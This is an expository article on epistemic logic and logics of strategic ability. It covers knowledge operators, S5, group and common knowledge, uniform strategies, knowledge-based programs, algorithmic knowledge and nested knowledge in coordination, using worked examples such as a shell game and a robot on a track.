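# Knowledge Operators and Perfect Recall in Logics of Strategic Ability

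## Knowledge operators, games and strategies: the basic definitions

Epistemic logic formalizes reasoning about knowledge by adding to ordinary logic an operator K_a, read "agent a knows that". Its formulas can describe what agents know, including what they know about other agents' knowledge, as well as how things are. Logics of strategic ability are more recent and grew out of temporal logic and game theory. Their formulas describe what a player or group of players can bring about whatever everyone else does. This ability depends on knowledge, because players can act only on information they have. For example, a player can reliably carry out the plan "pick the shell with the ball under it" only if they know which shell that is. What players know during a game depends in turn on how much of the earlier play they remember. Perfect recall is the assumption that they remember everything they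 observed.

### A shell game

The basic terms are easiest to define using a small game, such as this one from *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities* by Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici. A shuffler puts a ball in one of two open shells, left or right, and the guesser sees where it goes. The shuffler then turns the shells over, hiding the ball, but does not shuffle them. The guesser picks a shell and wins if it contains the ball.

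The game has seven states:

- q0, the start, before the shuffler has placed the ball;
- q1 and q1', with the shells open and the ball on the left (q1) or on the right (q1');
- q2 and q2', with the shells closed and the ball on the left (q2) or on the right (q2');
- q3, where the guesser has won, and q3', where the guesser has lost.

From q2, picking the left shell leads to q3 and picking the right one leads to q3'. From q2', the outcomes are reversed. Once play reaches q3 or q3', it stays there forever.

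An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is simply true or false at each state. Bulling and colleagues need only one, "win", which is true at q3 and nowhere else. To talk about what the guesser knows it helps to have another, and "left" is an addition to their game: it is true at q1 and q2, where the ball is on the left, and false at the other five states. (It stops tracking the ball once the game is over, because play can arrive at q3 with the ball on either side.)

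Each agent a has an indistinguishability relation, ∼_a, which links two states when a has the same information in both. The shuffler, s, can tell all seven states apart, so ∼_s links each state only to itself. The guesser, g, can tell every pair of states apart except q2 and q2', because two closed shells look the same wherever the ball is.

Bulling and colleagues state explicitly that the relation records how two states look, "independent of the history of events that led to them", so that link does not imply that the guesser has forgotten where the ball went. A guesser who watched the placement and remembers it has more information than the look of the shells provides, and representing that information requires a relation between whole courses of play.

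### What it takes to know something

The operator K_a gets its meaning from the relation. For a model M (the states, the relations and the table of which atomic propositions are true where) and a state q, the truth condition is

M, q ⊨ K_a φ if and only if M, q' ⊨ φ for every state q' with q ∼_a q'.

Agent a knows φ when φ is true in every state that a cannot distinguish from the actual one. At q1 the only such state for the guesser is q1 itself, and "left" is true there, so K_g left is true. The guesser cannot distinguish q2 from q2'. Since "left" is true at q2 and false at q2', K_g left and K_g ¬left are both false at q2. The guesser does not know from the look of the shells whether the ball is on the left. The shuffler does know, so K_s left is true at q2.

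Knowledge operators can also be nested. The formula K_s ¬K_g left means that the shuffler knows that the guesser does not know that left is true. It holds at q2, because the shuffler considers only q2 possible there and K_g left is false at q2.

Nothing so far restricts the relation, but indistinguishability requires three properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains. The relation is reflexive, because no information lets an agent tell a state from itself. It is symmetric, because if q looks like q' then q' looks like q. It is transitive, because if q gives the same information as q', and q' the same as q'', then q gives the same information as q''. A relation with these three properties is an equivalence relation. It divides the states into separate cells, and an agent has the same information throughout a cell and different information in different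 cells. The guesser has one cell of two states, {q2, q2'}, and five cells of one state each.

Four principles about knowledge follow from the division into cells. Together they characterise the logic known as S5.

| Principle | Formula | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| What is known is true | K_a φ → φ | The actual state belongs to its own cell, so whatever is true throughout the cell is true there. |
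| Positive introspection | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | Every state in the cell has the same cell, so if φ is true throughout it, K_a φ is true at each of its states. |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | If φ fails somewhere in the cell, a fails to know φ at every state of the cell. |
| Closure under known implication | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | If φ → ψ and φ are both true throughout the cell, so is ψ. |

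The closure principle holds for any relation, since its justification doesn't depend on cells. The other principles require the relation to have particular properties. Positive introspection can be derived from the rest, but most authors list it for clarity. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, add the usual rules of propositional logic and a rule that agents know every theorem. The resulting system proves exactly the formulas that are true at every state of every model with equivalence relations.

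### Is this knowledge?

The knowledge operator does not quite capture knowledge in the everyday sense. Closure, together with the rule that agents know every theorem, makes agents logically omniscient, which means they know all the consequences of what they know. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of someone who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar, and who must therefore know what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be.

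Negative introspection has drawn the most criticism. Jaakko Hintikka, the philosopher whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* founded the modern subject, accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did so because the relation he had in mind is not symmetric. When an agent learns something new, the later situation is compatible with what the agent knew earlier, but the earlier situation is not compatible with what the agent knows later, because the agent knew less in the earlier one.

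These objections matter less for games than they may seem to. The rules of a game determine what each player sees, and K_a describes the information this gives the player, whether or not the player has drawn every conclusion from it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give a similar example from computing, in which one processor can read the variables x and y, and another can read y and z. Two states look alike to the first processor exactly when they agree on x and y, so indistinguishability is an equivalence relation by construction. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, build the same idea into their general framework, where each agent has a "local state" at each moment and cannot distinguish two moments if its local state is the same at both. However, the idealisation can overstate what ordinary reasoners can do. If a perfect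 reasoner lacks the information to carry out a plan, an ordinary one lacks it too, but an ordinary reasoner may also be unable to carry out a plan that a perfect reasoner could.

This informational reading is the one that spread outside philosophy. G. H. von Wright had begun the formal study of knowledge in 1951, and Hintikka interpreted it in terms of possible situations. The economist Robert Aumann used an equivalent framework of partitions in 1976, and Daniel Lehmann's work of 1984 brought the indistinguishability reading to computer science. In the same year Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses first presented *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, which carried the idea into distributed computing. They treat communication between machines as a change in the system's state of knowledge and focus largely on what groups know.

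### What groups know

There are three standard ways for a group A to know something, and each has its own operator.

The formula E_A φ ("everyone in A knows φ") holds when each member of A knows φ. This means that φ is true at every state that at least one member cannot distinguish from the actual one.

Distributed knowledge, D_A φ, is what the members of a group A would know if they pooled their information. If one member can rule out a state, the group can too, so φ has to be true only at the states that no member can distinguish from the actual one. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this with two mothers, Alice and Betty, whose daughters are each either at the playground or at the library. Each girl must call her own mother if she is at the playground without the other girl. Neither mother gets a call. Alice can infer that if her daughter is at the playground, Betty's is too, and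 Betty can infer the converse. The mothers therefore have distributed knowledge that the girls are in the same place, although neither knows it individually.

Common knowledge, C_A φ, is the strongest of the three. It requires that everyone in A knows φ, that everyone in A knows that everyone in A knows it, and so on without end. Equivalently, φ must be true at every state reachable from the actual one by a chain of links, each belonging to some member of A. In the shell game, the guesser's ignorance at q2 is common knowledge according to the state relations, because the only states reachable from q2 are q2 and q2', and at both the guesser does not know whether the ball is on the left.

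A small uncertainty about timing can also prevent common knowledge. Suppose a message arrives either immediately or one second after it is sent, both parties know this, and the receiver had no idea when to expect it. The sender sends it at noon and it arrives immediately. For all the receiver knows, it was sent one second before noon. If it had been, the sender would have thought it possible that it arrived immediately, in which case the receiver would have thought it possible that it was sent two seconds before noon. The same reasoning can be repeated indefinitely. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues conclude, there is no time, however early, for which the parties have common knowledge that the message was sent at that time or later.

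The three notions are ordered by strength. C_A φ implies E_A φ, which implies K_a φ for each member a, which implies D_A φ, and for groups of two or more none of these implications reverses in general. With finitely many agents, E_A φ is only an abbreviation for "a knows φ and b knows φ and…". Common knowledge cannot be written out this way, because it requires infinitely many conditions and formulas are finite, but one axiom and one rule suffice to reason about it. The axiom is C_A φ → E_A(φ ∧ C_A φ), meaning that if φ is common knowledge, then everyone knows both φ and that it is common knowledge. The rule lets one derive φ → C_A ψ from φ → E_A(ψ ∧ φ). Informally, if everyone knows both φ and ψ whenever φ is true, then ψ is common knowledge whenever φ is true.

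### Moves, histories and strategies

So far the shell game has been a set of states with information attached, without any moves. The standard way to add moves is to use a concurrent game structure. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced both this structure and the ability operator. The structure consists of a set of players, a set of states, a labelling that gives the atomic propositions true at each state, a non-empty set of moves for each player at each state, and a transition function. At each step all the players choose a move simultaneously, and the transition function determines the next state from the current state and all their moves.

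Turn-based games are a special case in which only one player has a real choice at each state. The shell game is an example. At q2 the guesser can pick left or right, while the shuffler's only move is "do nothing".

A game structure for imperfect information adds an indistinguishability relation for each player. A player must have the same moves available in indistinguishable states, since otherwise the player could use the available moves to tell the states apart. For example, the guesser has the same two picks at q2 and q2'.

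A history is a finite record of play so far. Bulling and colleagues define it as a sequence of states, such as q0 q1 q2, in which each state results from some combination of moves in the one before. Other authors also record the moves. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) defines a history as alternating between states and combinations of moves, and applies the observation relation to both, which makes it possible to model players who do not see every move the others make. A path is an infinite sequence of states, such as q0 q1 q2 q3 q3 q3….

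A strategy is a complete plan for one player. It may assign a move to every history, so that the choice can depend on everything that has happened. A memoryless strategy instead assigns a move to every state, regardless of how play got there. Both kinds are in current use. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) defines strategies as functions from states to actions, while Bulling and colleagues define them on histories. A group's joint strategy consists of one strategy for each member.

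This definition allows a strategy to use information the player does not have. "Pick left at q2 and right at q2'" is a function from states to moves, but a player who can see only the outside of the shells cannot follow it. The remedy is to admit only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same move wherever the player has the same information. A memoryless strategy must prescribe the same move at any two states that ∼_a links. A strategy on histories must prescribe the same move after any two histories that the player cannot tell apart. Bulling and colleagues count two histories as indistinguishable when they have the same length and look alike at every step.

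A uniform memoryless strategy for the guesser must therefore assign the same shell to q2 and q2'. A uniform strategy on histories may assign different shells to q0 q1 q2 and q0 q1' q2', because the guesser could tell these histories apart while the shells were open. This difference between the two kinds of strategy will determine who can win. In a group, each member's strategy must be uniform with respect to what that member can observe, whatever the others can see.

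Early work on combining knowledge with ability did not impose this restriction. Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge's alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL) extended the logic of Alur and colleagues with the knowledge operators K_a, E_A and C_A. As *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) notes, the original version added these operators without changing the existing account of strategies, so an agent could count as able to do something without the knowledge needed to do it. Uniform strategies have since become the norm. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) describes uniform memoryless strategies as a standard semantics for imperfect information that is directly relevant to verification tools such as MCMAS.

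### The language of ability

With strategies in place, the ability operator is short to define. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ means that group A has a joint strategy that guarantees γ whatever the others do, or in other words that γ is true on every path that can result when the members of A follow that strategy. Here γ describes how play unfolds over time, and it uses four temporal operators:

- X φ: φ is true at the next state;
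- F φ: φ is true now or at some later state;
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later state;
- φ U ψ: ψ is true now or at some later state, and φ is true at every state until then.

F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. Many papers, including Bulling and colleagues', write X, F and G as a circle, a diamond and a box.

The formula ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win means that the guesser has a strategy to win eventually, and ⟨⟨s⟩⟩X K_g left means that the shuffler can ensure that at the next step the guesser knows the ball is on the left. In the logic ATL, every temporal operator comes directly after an ability operator, as in both of these formulas. The richer logic ATL\* allows arbitrarily complex temporal formulas after an ability operator. Bulling and colleagues use it to express a requirement on secure communication, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F K_b m ∧ G ¬K_c m), which means that agent a can ensure that b eventually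 learns the message m and that c never does. A single strategy must achieve both, which is a stronger requirement than having a separate strategy for each.

Under imperfect information, the definition leaves open whether the strategy has to succeed only from the actual state (objective ability) or from every state the players consider possible (subjective ability). Perfect information and perfect recall are different assumptions about the players, despite their similar names. Perfect information means that a player can always tell the current state from every other, while perfect recall means that a player retains everything they have observed, however little that was.

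## Knowledge of facts and the choices it permits

A uniform strategy prescribes the same move whenever an agent has the same information. The truth of K_a φ also depends only on agent a's information, so the knowledge operator is well suited to describing the choices open to an agent. An agent can always follow a plan that depends on whether it knows φ, even though it may be unable to follow one that depends on whether φ is true.

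### Tests an agent can carry out

Agent a can follow the rule "if p, do α; otherwise do β", where α and β are different actions, only if the rule prescribes the same action at any two states that a cannot distinguish. So p must have the same truth value throughout each of a's cells. Agent a then always knows whether p, since either K_a p or K_a ¬p is true at every state. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (2020) calls atoms that meet this condition "local variables". In the shell game, "win" is a local variable of the guesser, but "left" is not, because its truth value differs between q2 and q2'.

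The rule "if K_a p, do α; otherwise do β" needs no such condition. Because ∼_a is an equivalence relation, positive and negative introspection hold, so K_a p is either true throughout a cell or false throughout it. Agent a can therefore always carry out the test, however little a knows about p. The same argument covers agents with memory, for whom ∼_a links histories instead of states.

A plan that an agent can carry out may still fail. Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, describe a blind agent at a light switch who can either toggle it or do nothing. The rule "if the light is on, do nothing; otherwise toggle" would always leave the light on, but the agent cannot follow it. The agent can follow "if K_a light, do nothing; otherwise toggle". But because the agent never knows that the light is on, following this rule means always toggling, which turns the light off if it was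 on.

Conversely, any uniform memoryless strategy can be written as a list of rules that test knowledge, provided the language has enough atoms. If each cell c has an atom p_c that is true at exactly the states in c, then K_a p_c is true at exactly those states too, and the rule for each cell is "if K_a p_c, do the move for c".

### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

Knowledge tests show how knowledge can guide action. One can also infer what an agent must know from what it does. Yoram Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if φ must hold whenever a does α, then a must know φ when doing α.

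One of his examples is a bank whose cash machines may pay only customers with good credit. Alice has good credit, but today the machine cannot communicate with the rest of the bank. It must turn her away, because it cannot distinguish her from a customer without good credit and would pay that customer too. Although the bank's rule is only about the customer's credit, a machine that follows it can pay only when it knows that the credit is good.

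To make the principle precise, Moses uses runs, which are complete courses of events, and points, each of which consists of a run and a time. A system is a set of runs. As before, an agent cannot distinguish two points if its local state, the information it can use, is the same at both. The theorem rests on two definitions:

- φ is a *necessary condition* for α if φ is true at every point of the system where a does α.
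- α is a *conscious action* for a if a's local state determines whether a does α. If a does α at one point, it also does α at every point it cannot distinguish from that one.

The theorem is that if α is a conscious action for a and φ is a necessary condition for α, then K_a φ is also a necessary condition for α. To prove it, suppose that a does α at some point where K_a φ is false. By the truth condition for K_a, φ is false at some point that a cannot distinguish from this one. Since α is a conscious action, a does α there as well, which contradicts the assumption that φ is a necessary condition for α.

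The theorem assumes nothing about timing, memory or how agents communicate, but it requires α to be a conscious action. Moses notes that all of an agent's actions are conscious if the agent follows a deterministic protocol and can move at every step. An action may not be conscious when something outside the agent helps determine whether it happens. Suppose a separate device locked the cash drawer whenever a customer lacked credit. The machine would then pay only customers with credit, without needing to know which customers had it.

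How an agent can acquire the knowledge it needs depends on what the other agents are doing. In another of Moses's examples, four agents in a network each start with a number, and Agent 1 must print the largest of the four and nothing else. Agent 1 has 75 and Agent 2 has 100, which is the largest. By the principle, Agent 1 can print 100 only when it knows that 100 is the maximum. If agents report only their own numbers, receiving 100 from Agent 2 is not enough, because Agent 3 might have 150. But if numbers pass along a line from Agent 4 to Agent 1, and each agent forwards the larger of its own number and the one it received, that single message is enough. Even receiving all four numbers is not enough if Agent 1 thinks there may be a fifth agent.

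Agents can also learn from not receiving messages. Suppose that all the agents start at time 0, that messages take one step, and that agents forward a number only if it is larger than any they have already sent. Agent 1 also knows that no other agent is more than three steps away. It receives 100 at time 1 and no messages after that. At time 3 it knows that 100 is the maximum, because a larger number would have reached it by then.

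In this example, knowing the maximum is also sufficient for printing it safely, though the theorem establishes only that it is necessary. Some preconditions concern what another agent knows. These lead to nested knowledge, which the next section covers.

### Programs with knowledge tests

Designers often find it easier to specify first what agents should do when they know certain things, and to work out later how the agents will come to know them. *Reasoning about Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) develops this idea as knowledge-based programs. Such a program is a list of clauses of the form "if t and k, do α", where t is an ordinary test on the agent's local state and k is a knowledge test, built from formulas of the form K_a φ. In a simple example from *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018), the agent adds 1 to y if it knows that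 x = 0, and otherwise does nothing.

A standard example is sending one bit over a line that may lose messages. An ordinary program for the sender is "keep sending the bit until an acknowledgement arrives". The knowledge-based version is "keep sending the bit until you know that the receiver has it". Suppose the line is reliable and every message takes exactly five rounds. Halpern and Moses calculate that the ordinary program sends the bit ten times, since the acknowledgement arrives after ten rounds. The knowledge-based program sends it only five times, because after five rounds the sender knows that the first message has arrived.

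A computer cannot run a knowledge-based program directly. Whether K_a φ is true at a local state depends on every point where a has that local state, and therefore on the whole set of possible runs. The possible runs depend on what the agents do, which depends on the results of the knowledge tests.

Fagin and colleagues deal with this circularity by defining when an ordinary protocol, which assigns actions to local states, implements a knowledge-based program. The program's knowledge tests are evaluated over all the runs that the protocol generates. The protocol implements the program if the two prescribe the same actions at every local state that arises in those runs. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) expresses the same idea in terms of strategies, where a potential implementation is a joint strategy and the knowledge tests refer to the system that results from following it. The definition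 amounts to an equation with the set of runs on both sides. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* points out that such an equation may have no solutions, one solution or many.

A one-bit example illustrates all three cases. An agent sees only the current value of a bit that starts at 0, and in each round it can either set the bit to 1 or do nothing. It has no clock, so its local state stays the same in every round until it acts. It therefore cannot plan to wait for three rounds and then act. Its only possible protocols are to set the bit in the first round or never to set it.

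- **Two implementations.** The program is "if K_a F(bit = 1), set the bit to 1". An agent that sets the bit at once knows that the bit will be 1, so the program requires it to set the bit. An agent that never sets it does not know this, because it is false, so the program requires it to do nothing. Both protocols implement the program.
- **No implementation.** The program is "if K_a ¬F(bit = 1), set the bit to 1". An agent that never sets the bit knows that it will never be 1, so the program requires it to set the bit. If it does set the bit, the test is false and the program requires it to do nothing.
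- **One implementation.** The program is "if K_a (bit = 0), set the bit to 1". The agent can see that the bit is 0 whatever it is going to do later, so it must set the bit in the first round.

Fagin and colleagues give the programs with two implementations and with none; the program with one is a variation on them. The tests that cause the trouble concern the agent's own future actions, but a program can have several implementations even if it never mentions the future. Their example is a robot on a track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It starts at 0, and at each step the environment either moves it forward one position or leaves it where it is. The robot can only choose whether to halt permanently. Its only information is a sensor reading that is always within one position of its true location. The robot is supposed to stop at position 2, 3 or 4, and its program is "if you know that you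 are at 2, 3 or 4, halt".

When the sensor reads 3, the robot always knows that it is in the target area, but whether it knows this at a reading of 4 depends on its own protocol. If it halts only when the reading is 3, it may travel past the target area, because the sensor may never show 3. A reading of 4 could then mean that it is at position 5, so it does not know that it is in the area. If it instead halts when the reading is 3, 4 or 5, it never gets past position 4, because the reading there must be one of these. A reading of 4 therefore means that it is at 3 or 4, and a reading of 5 means that it is at 4, so in both cases it knows that it is in the target area.

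Both protocols implement the program, but only halting at 3, 4 or 5 guarantees that the robot stops. If the robot also has a clock, this protocol becomes the only implementation. At time 3 the robot has moved at most three positions, so a reading of 4 means it is at position 3. Similarly, a robot that reaches position 4 at time 4 knows that it is in the target area, whatever its sensor shows, and halts there.

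Fagin and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from what agents would do in situations that never arise, a knowledge-based program has exactly one implementation if its tests contain no temporal operators, every agent always knows the time, and the set of admissible runs meets a technical condition. The proof builds the runs one round at a time. Because agents know the time, what they know about the current situation at time m depends only on what could have happened up to m, so the runs built so far determine what the agents do next.

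Programs with no implementation can be less contrived than the one-bit example. Halpern and Moses return to the reliable line with a five-round delay, where one message is enough, so it seems wasteful for the sender to keep sending until the bit has arrived. The natural improvement is "if you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing; otherwise send it". But if the sender is going to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not send it. If it is never going to send the bit, the bit will never arrive, so it should send it. Therefore no protocol implements this program. The program appeared in a draft of *Reasoning about Knowledge*, and nobody noticed the problem for several months.

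The difficulty arises because agents know which protocol they are following, including what it will have them do later. Halpern and Moses solve it with a new test, under which the sender should stop once it believes that the bit would arrive even if it sent nothing more. Evaluating this condition requires considering runs in which the sender departs from its protocol. With the new test, the sender sends the bit exactly once.

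### Why knowledge of single atoms is not enough

A list of the atoms whose truth values an agent knows is not enough to determine what it can do, as the following example shows. Let p and q be atoms, and suppose that all four combinations of truth values are possible. Agent a cannot distinguish any of the four states. Agent b can tell only whether p and q have the same truth value, so b has two cells, one where the values match and one where they differ. Neither agent ever knows the truth value of p or of q.

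Suppose each agent has a lock with two buttons, "same" and "different", which opens only if the agent presses the button that correctly describes the truth values of p and q. Agent b can open the lock in all four states by following the rule "if K_b (p ↔ q), press 'same'; otherwise press 'different'". Agent a must press the same button in all four states, and either button leaves the lock shut in two of them. The agents know exactly the same atoms, but only b can be sure of opening the lock. Explaining this difference requires the compound formula K_b (p ↔ q).

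Models of strategic ability usually introduce imperfect information by letting each agent observe only some of the atoms (Dima, Maubert and Pinchinat, *The Expressive Power of Epistemic μ-Calculus*, 2014). *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (2016) defines such models precisely. A state is an assignment of truth values to the atoms, each agent a observes a fixed set O_a of atoms, and agent a cannot distinguish two states if they agree on every atom in O_a.

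These models are compact, but they cannot represent many kinds of information an agent might have. With two atoms and all four states possible, an agent can observe neither atom, only p, only q, or both, so the model can represent only four of the fifteen ways to divide the states into cells. b's division is one of the other eleven. With three atoms and all eight states possible, the model can represent only 8 of the 4,140 possible divisions.

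Adding atoms removes the restriction. If a new atom r is true exactly when p and q have the same truth value, then b is an agent who observes r. *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking* points out that one can recast any finite model with indistinguishability relations in this form, although it may need extra atoms. Anyone who models a game by listing observable atoms therefore has to include every combination of facts an agent can detect directly.

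Such atoms are still needed when visibility can change during play. In *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022), an atom vis(v, a) means that agent a can see v, and agents can make the atoms they control visible to others. An agent who controls p and q can reveal either or both, but needs a separate atom to reveal whether they match without revealing their values.

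*What you get is what you see* (2019), which concerns automated planning, does let agents "see" compound formulas, in the sense of knowing whether they are true. However, an agent sees a formula only if it sees every variable in the formula, so b does not see whether p and q match. This rule also misses simpler cases. For example, an agent who sees that p is false knows that "p and q" is false without seeing q.

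### Available information and actual reasoning

The objection that K_a makes agents logically omniscient is weaker if K_a describes the information available to them rather than their reasoning. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this an external notion of knowledge because an observer attributes the knowledge to the agent.

Moses illustrates the idea with a bedside lamp. A switch in the "off" position knows, in this sense, that the lamp is not lit, but a switch in the "on" position does not know that the lamp is lit if the bulb can burn out or anything else can fail. He also applies the Knowledge of Preconditions principle to an imaginary jellyfish that never stings itself. The cell that fires the sting must have the information that its target is not part of the jellyfish, although the cell does not reason about this.

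Reasoning cannot replace missing information, so the informational reading is reliable for showing what agents cannot do. But when K_a φ is true, a uniform strategy can use φ even if the agent cannot work out what that strategy prescribes, so the reading is less reliable for showing what agents can do.

For example, an intercepted encrypted message may contain all the information needed to determine the original text. An eavesdropper without the key then knows that text in the sense of K_a. A rule such as "if you know that the message orders an attack, retreat" is executable in the sense defined earlier, because its result depends only on the eavesdropper's information. But carrying it out could take far more computing power than the eavesdropper has.

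Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, propose an alternative that takes computation into account. They split an agent's local state into data and an algorithm, which takes the data and a formula φ and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". "Yes" means the agent knows φ, "No" means it does not know φ (not that φ is false), and "?" means it cannot tell whether it knows φ. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written X_a φ, when the output is "Yes".

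The algorithm has to be part of the local state because the existence of a correct algorithm is not enough. For any question about whether agent a knows φ, either the algorithm that always answers "Yes" or the one that always answers "No" is correct, but an agent who could run both would still not know which to trust.

Algorithmic knowledge does not make agents logically omniscient, since an algorithm may return "Yes" for some formulas and "?" for their consequences. An algorithm may also return "Yes" for φ when the agent does not know φ, so in general X_a φ represents only a belief. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. If an agent's algorithm is sound, X_a φ implies K_a φ, and therefore φ.

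The agent can still execute the rule "if X_a φ, do α; otherwise do β", since whether X_a φ holds depends only on its local state, and it can now compute this. If the algorithm is sound, the agent does α only when φ is true, but it may do α less often than its information would allow. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a process A that keeps sending a message to B until B acknowledges it. A message from a third process, C, may already imply that B has received A's message. A then has enough information to stop, but it keeps sending because its program checks only for the acknowledgement.

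Two agents with the same data can also differ in what they are able to do. In blackjack, an expert has an advantage partly because they remember more of the cards and partly because they use a better algorithm to decide whether to draw another. Only the difference in memory affects K_a. To carry out a particular program, an agent's algorithm needs to give definite answers only to the tests in that program, at the local states where they come up.

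The Knowledge of Preconditions principle does not hold for algorithmic knowledge. A designer can prove that φ holds whenever a certain light is on, and build a machine that does α only when it detects the light. When the machine does α, it knows φ in the sense of K_a. But it may have no algorithm for answering questions about φ, because the designer has already done the reasoning.

### Inexact observation and positive introspection

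Algorithmic knowledge drops the assumption that agents reason perfectly. The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects positive introspection, the principle that if you know something, you know that you know it, and his objection applies even to perfect reasoners. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* traces the modern debate about the principle back to Hintikka.

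Williamson's argument concerns inexact observation. Suppose you are looking at a tree that is 10 metres tall, and you can judge its height only to within a metre. For simplicity, assume that heights are whole numbers of metres. You know that the tree is less than 12 metres tall. According to Williamson, knowledge requires a margin for error, so you know this only if it would still be true if the tree were a metre taller. The tree must therefore be less than 11 metres tall, and at 10 metres it is.

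Suppose positive introspection holds and you know this margin principle. Since you know that the tree is less than 12 metres tall, you know that you know it. You can therefore infer, and so come to know, that the tree is less than 11 metres tall. The margin principle then implies that the tree is less than 10 metres tall, which is false. Williamson concludes that positive introspection fails.

Indistinguishability here is not transitive. You cannot distinguish 10 metres from 11, or 11 from 12, but you can distinguish 10 from 12. This undermines the argument that knowledge tests are always executable. If the tree is 10 metres tall, you know that it is less than 12, but if it is 11 metres tall, you do not, because for all you know it might be 12. The test "do I know that the tree is less than 12 metres tall?" therefore has different results at two heights you cannot distinguish. Requiring the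 same action at any two indistinguishable heights would not help, because a chain of one-metre steps connects all the heights, so you would have to do the same thing whatever the height of the tree.

The proof of the Knowledge of Preconditions principle still holds, because it does not use transitivity. It assumes only that an agent who does α in one situation also does α in every situation it cannot distinguish from that one. This assumption is very strong when observation is inexact, because a chain of small steps, each too small for the agent to notice, can require it to do α even in situations it can distinguish from the first.

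The robot on the track shows how formal models usually avoid the problem. Its sensor is inexact, and the relation between positions that can produce the same reading is not transitive. Positions 2 and 4 can both produce a reading of 3, and positions 4 and 6 can both produce a reading of 5, but no reading is compatible with both 2 and 6. However, the robot's position affects its action only through the reading. If each situation includes both the position and the reading, two situations are indistinguishable to the robot if and only if they have the same reading. That relation is transitive, so positive introspection holds and the robot's knowledge tests are executable.

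Williamson would not accept this as a general account of human knowledge, because he thinks people's access to their own mental states is inexact too. A mental state is "luminous" if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are, and he argues that hardly any mental states are luminous. According to *Are We Luminous?*, his critics usually reject the margin-for-error premise of this argument, while he holds that it follows easily from his example and the idea that knowledge must be safe from error.

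The theory of strategies requires only that an agent's action depend on its local state as the strategy prescribes. The robot can halt at a reading of 3 without knowing that it knows where it is. Williamson's objection matters more when the agent is a person judging by eye, because it may then be unclear what should count as the reading.

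## Knowledge of what others know and how they play

The cash machine, robot and light switch examples concerned what an agent knows about the world. When the result of an agent's choice depends on what another agent does, the first agent may also need to know what the other knows.

### A dinner that may have moved

Suppose a and b have arranged to have dinner at their usual restaurant. Agent a may move the dinner to a new restaurant, in which case she sends b a single message, which may get lost. Let p be "the dinner has moved". There are three possible states:

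- u: a has not moved the dinner and has sent no message;
- v: a has moved the dinner, but the message got lost;
- w: a has moved the dinner and the message arrived.

Agent a knows whether she moved the dinner but not whether her message arrived, so ∼_a links v and w. Agent b knows only whether he received a message, so ∼_b links u and v.

At w, b can rule out both other states, so K_b p is true. At v, b cannot rule out u, so K_b p is false. Since a cannot distinguish w from v, K_a K_b p is false at w. At w, then, both agents know that the dinner has moved, but a does not know that b knows.

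Suppose b goes to the new restaurant if he knows that the dinner has moved, and otherwise to the usual one. Agent a wants to be wherever b is. She needs to go to the new restaurant at w and the usual one at v, but a uniform strategy must send her to the same place in both states, so she misses him in one of them. If b's phone returns a delivery receipt that never gets lost, a can distinguish v from w, so K_a K_b p is true at w. She learns more about what b knows, but nothing new about the dinner. She can now follow the rule "if K_a K_b p, go to the new restaurant; otherwise go to the usual one", and she meets b in all three states.

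The alternation depth of a formula measures this kind of nesting. K_b p has depth 1, and each switch to a different agent's knowledge operator adds 1, so K_a K_b p has depth 2. Repeating the same agent's operator does not increase the depth, because K_a K_a p is equivalent to K_a p.

### Acting in a fixed order

Longer chains of action require deeper nesting of knowledge. Ben-Zvi (2011), in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, gives the example of Charlie, whose bank has suspended his account. If Charlie makes a large enough deposit at his local branch, Bob at headquarters will reactivate the account. Alice holds a cheque from Charlie, and the bank will fine her if she tries to cash it before Bob has reactivated the account.

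Ben-Zvi calls this an ordered response problem. An unpredictable event, the trigger, must lead agents 1, 2, …, k to act. No agent may act before its predecessor in the list or without the trigger. He proves that when agent j acts, the formula K_j K_{j−1} … K_1 (the trigger has occurred) must be true. So Alice must know that Bob knows that Charlie has made the deposit.

Moses derives a more general version from the principle that agents must know the preconditions of their actions. In the cheque example, Bob reactivates the account only if Charlie has made the deposit, so Bob must know about the deposit when he acts. Alice cashes the cheque only if Bob has acted. If Bob remembers acting, he still knows about the deposit when Alice cashes the cheque. Bob's knowledge is therefore a precondition of Alice's action, so she must know that he knows about the deposit. If a fourth person had to wait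 for Alice, the same step would add another knowledge operator.

The theorem needs the assumption about Bob's memory. If he forgot everything after reactivating the account, Alice could still cash the cheque safely, but she would know only that Bob *knew* about the deposit. Moses points out that the assumption is much weaker than perfect recall, because one extra bit in each agent's local state is enough to record whether the agent has acted.

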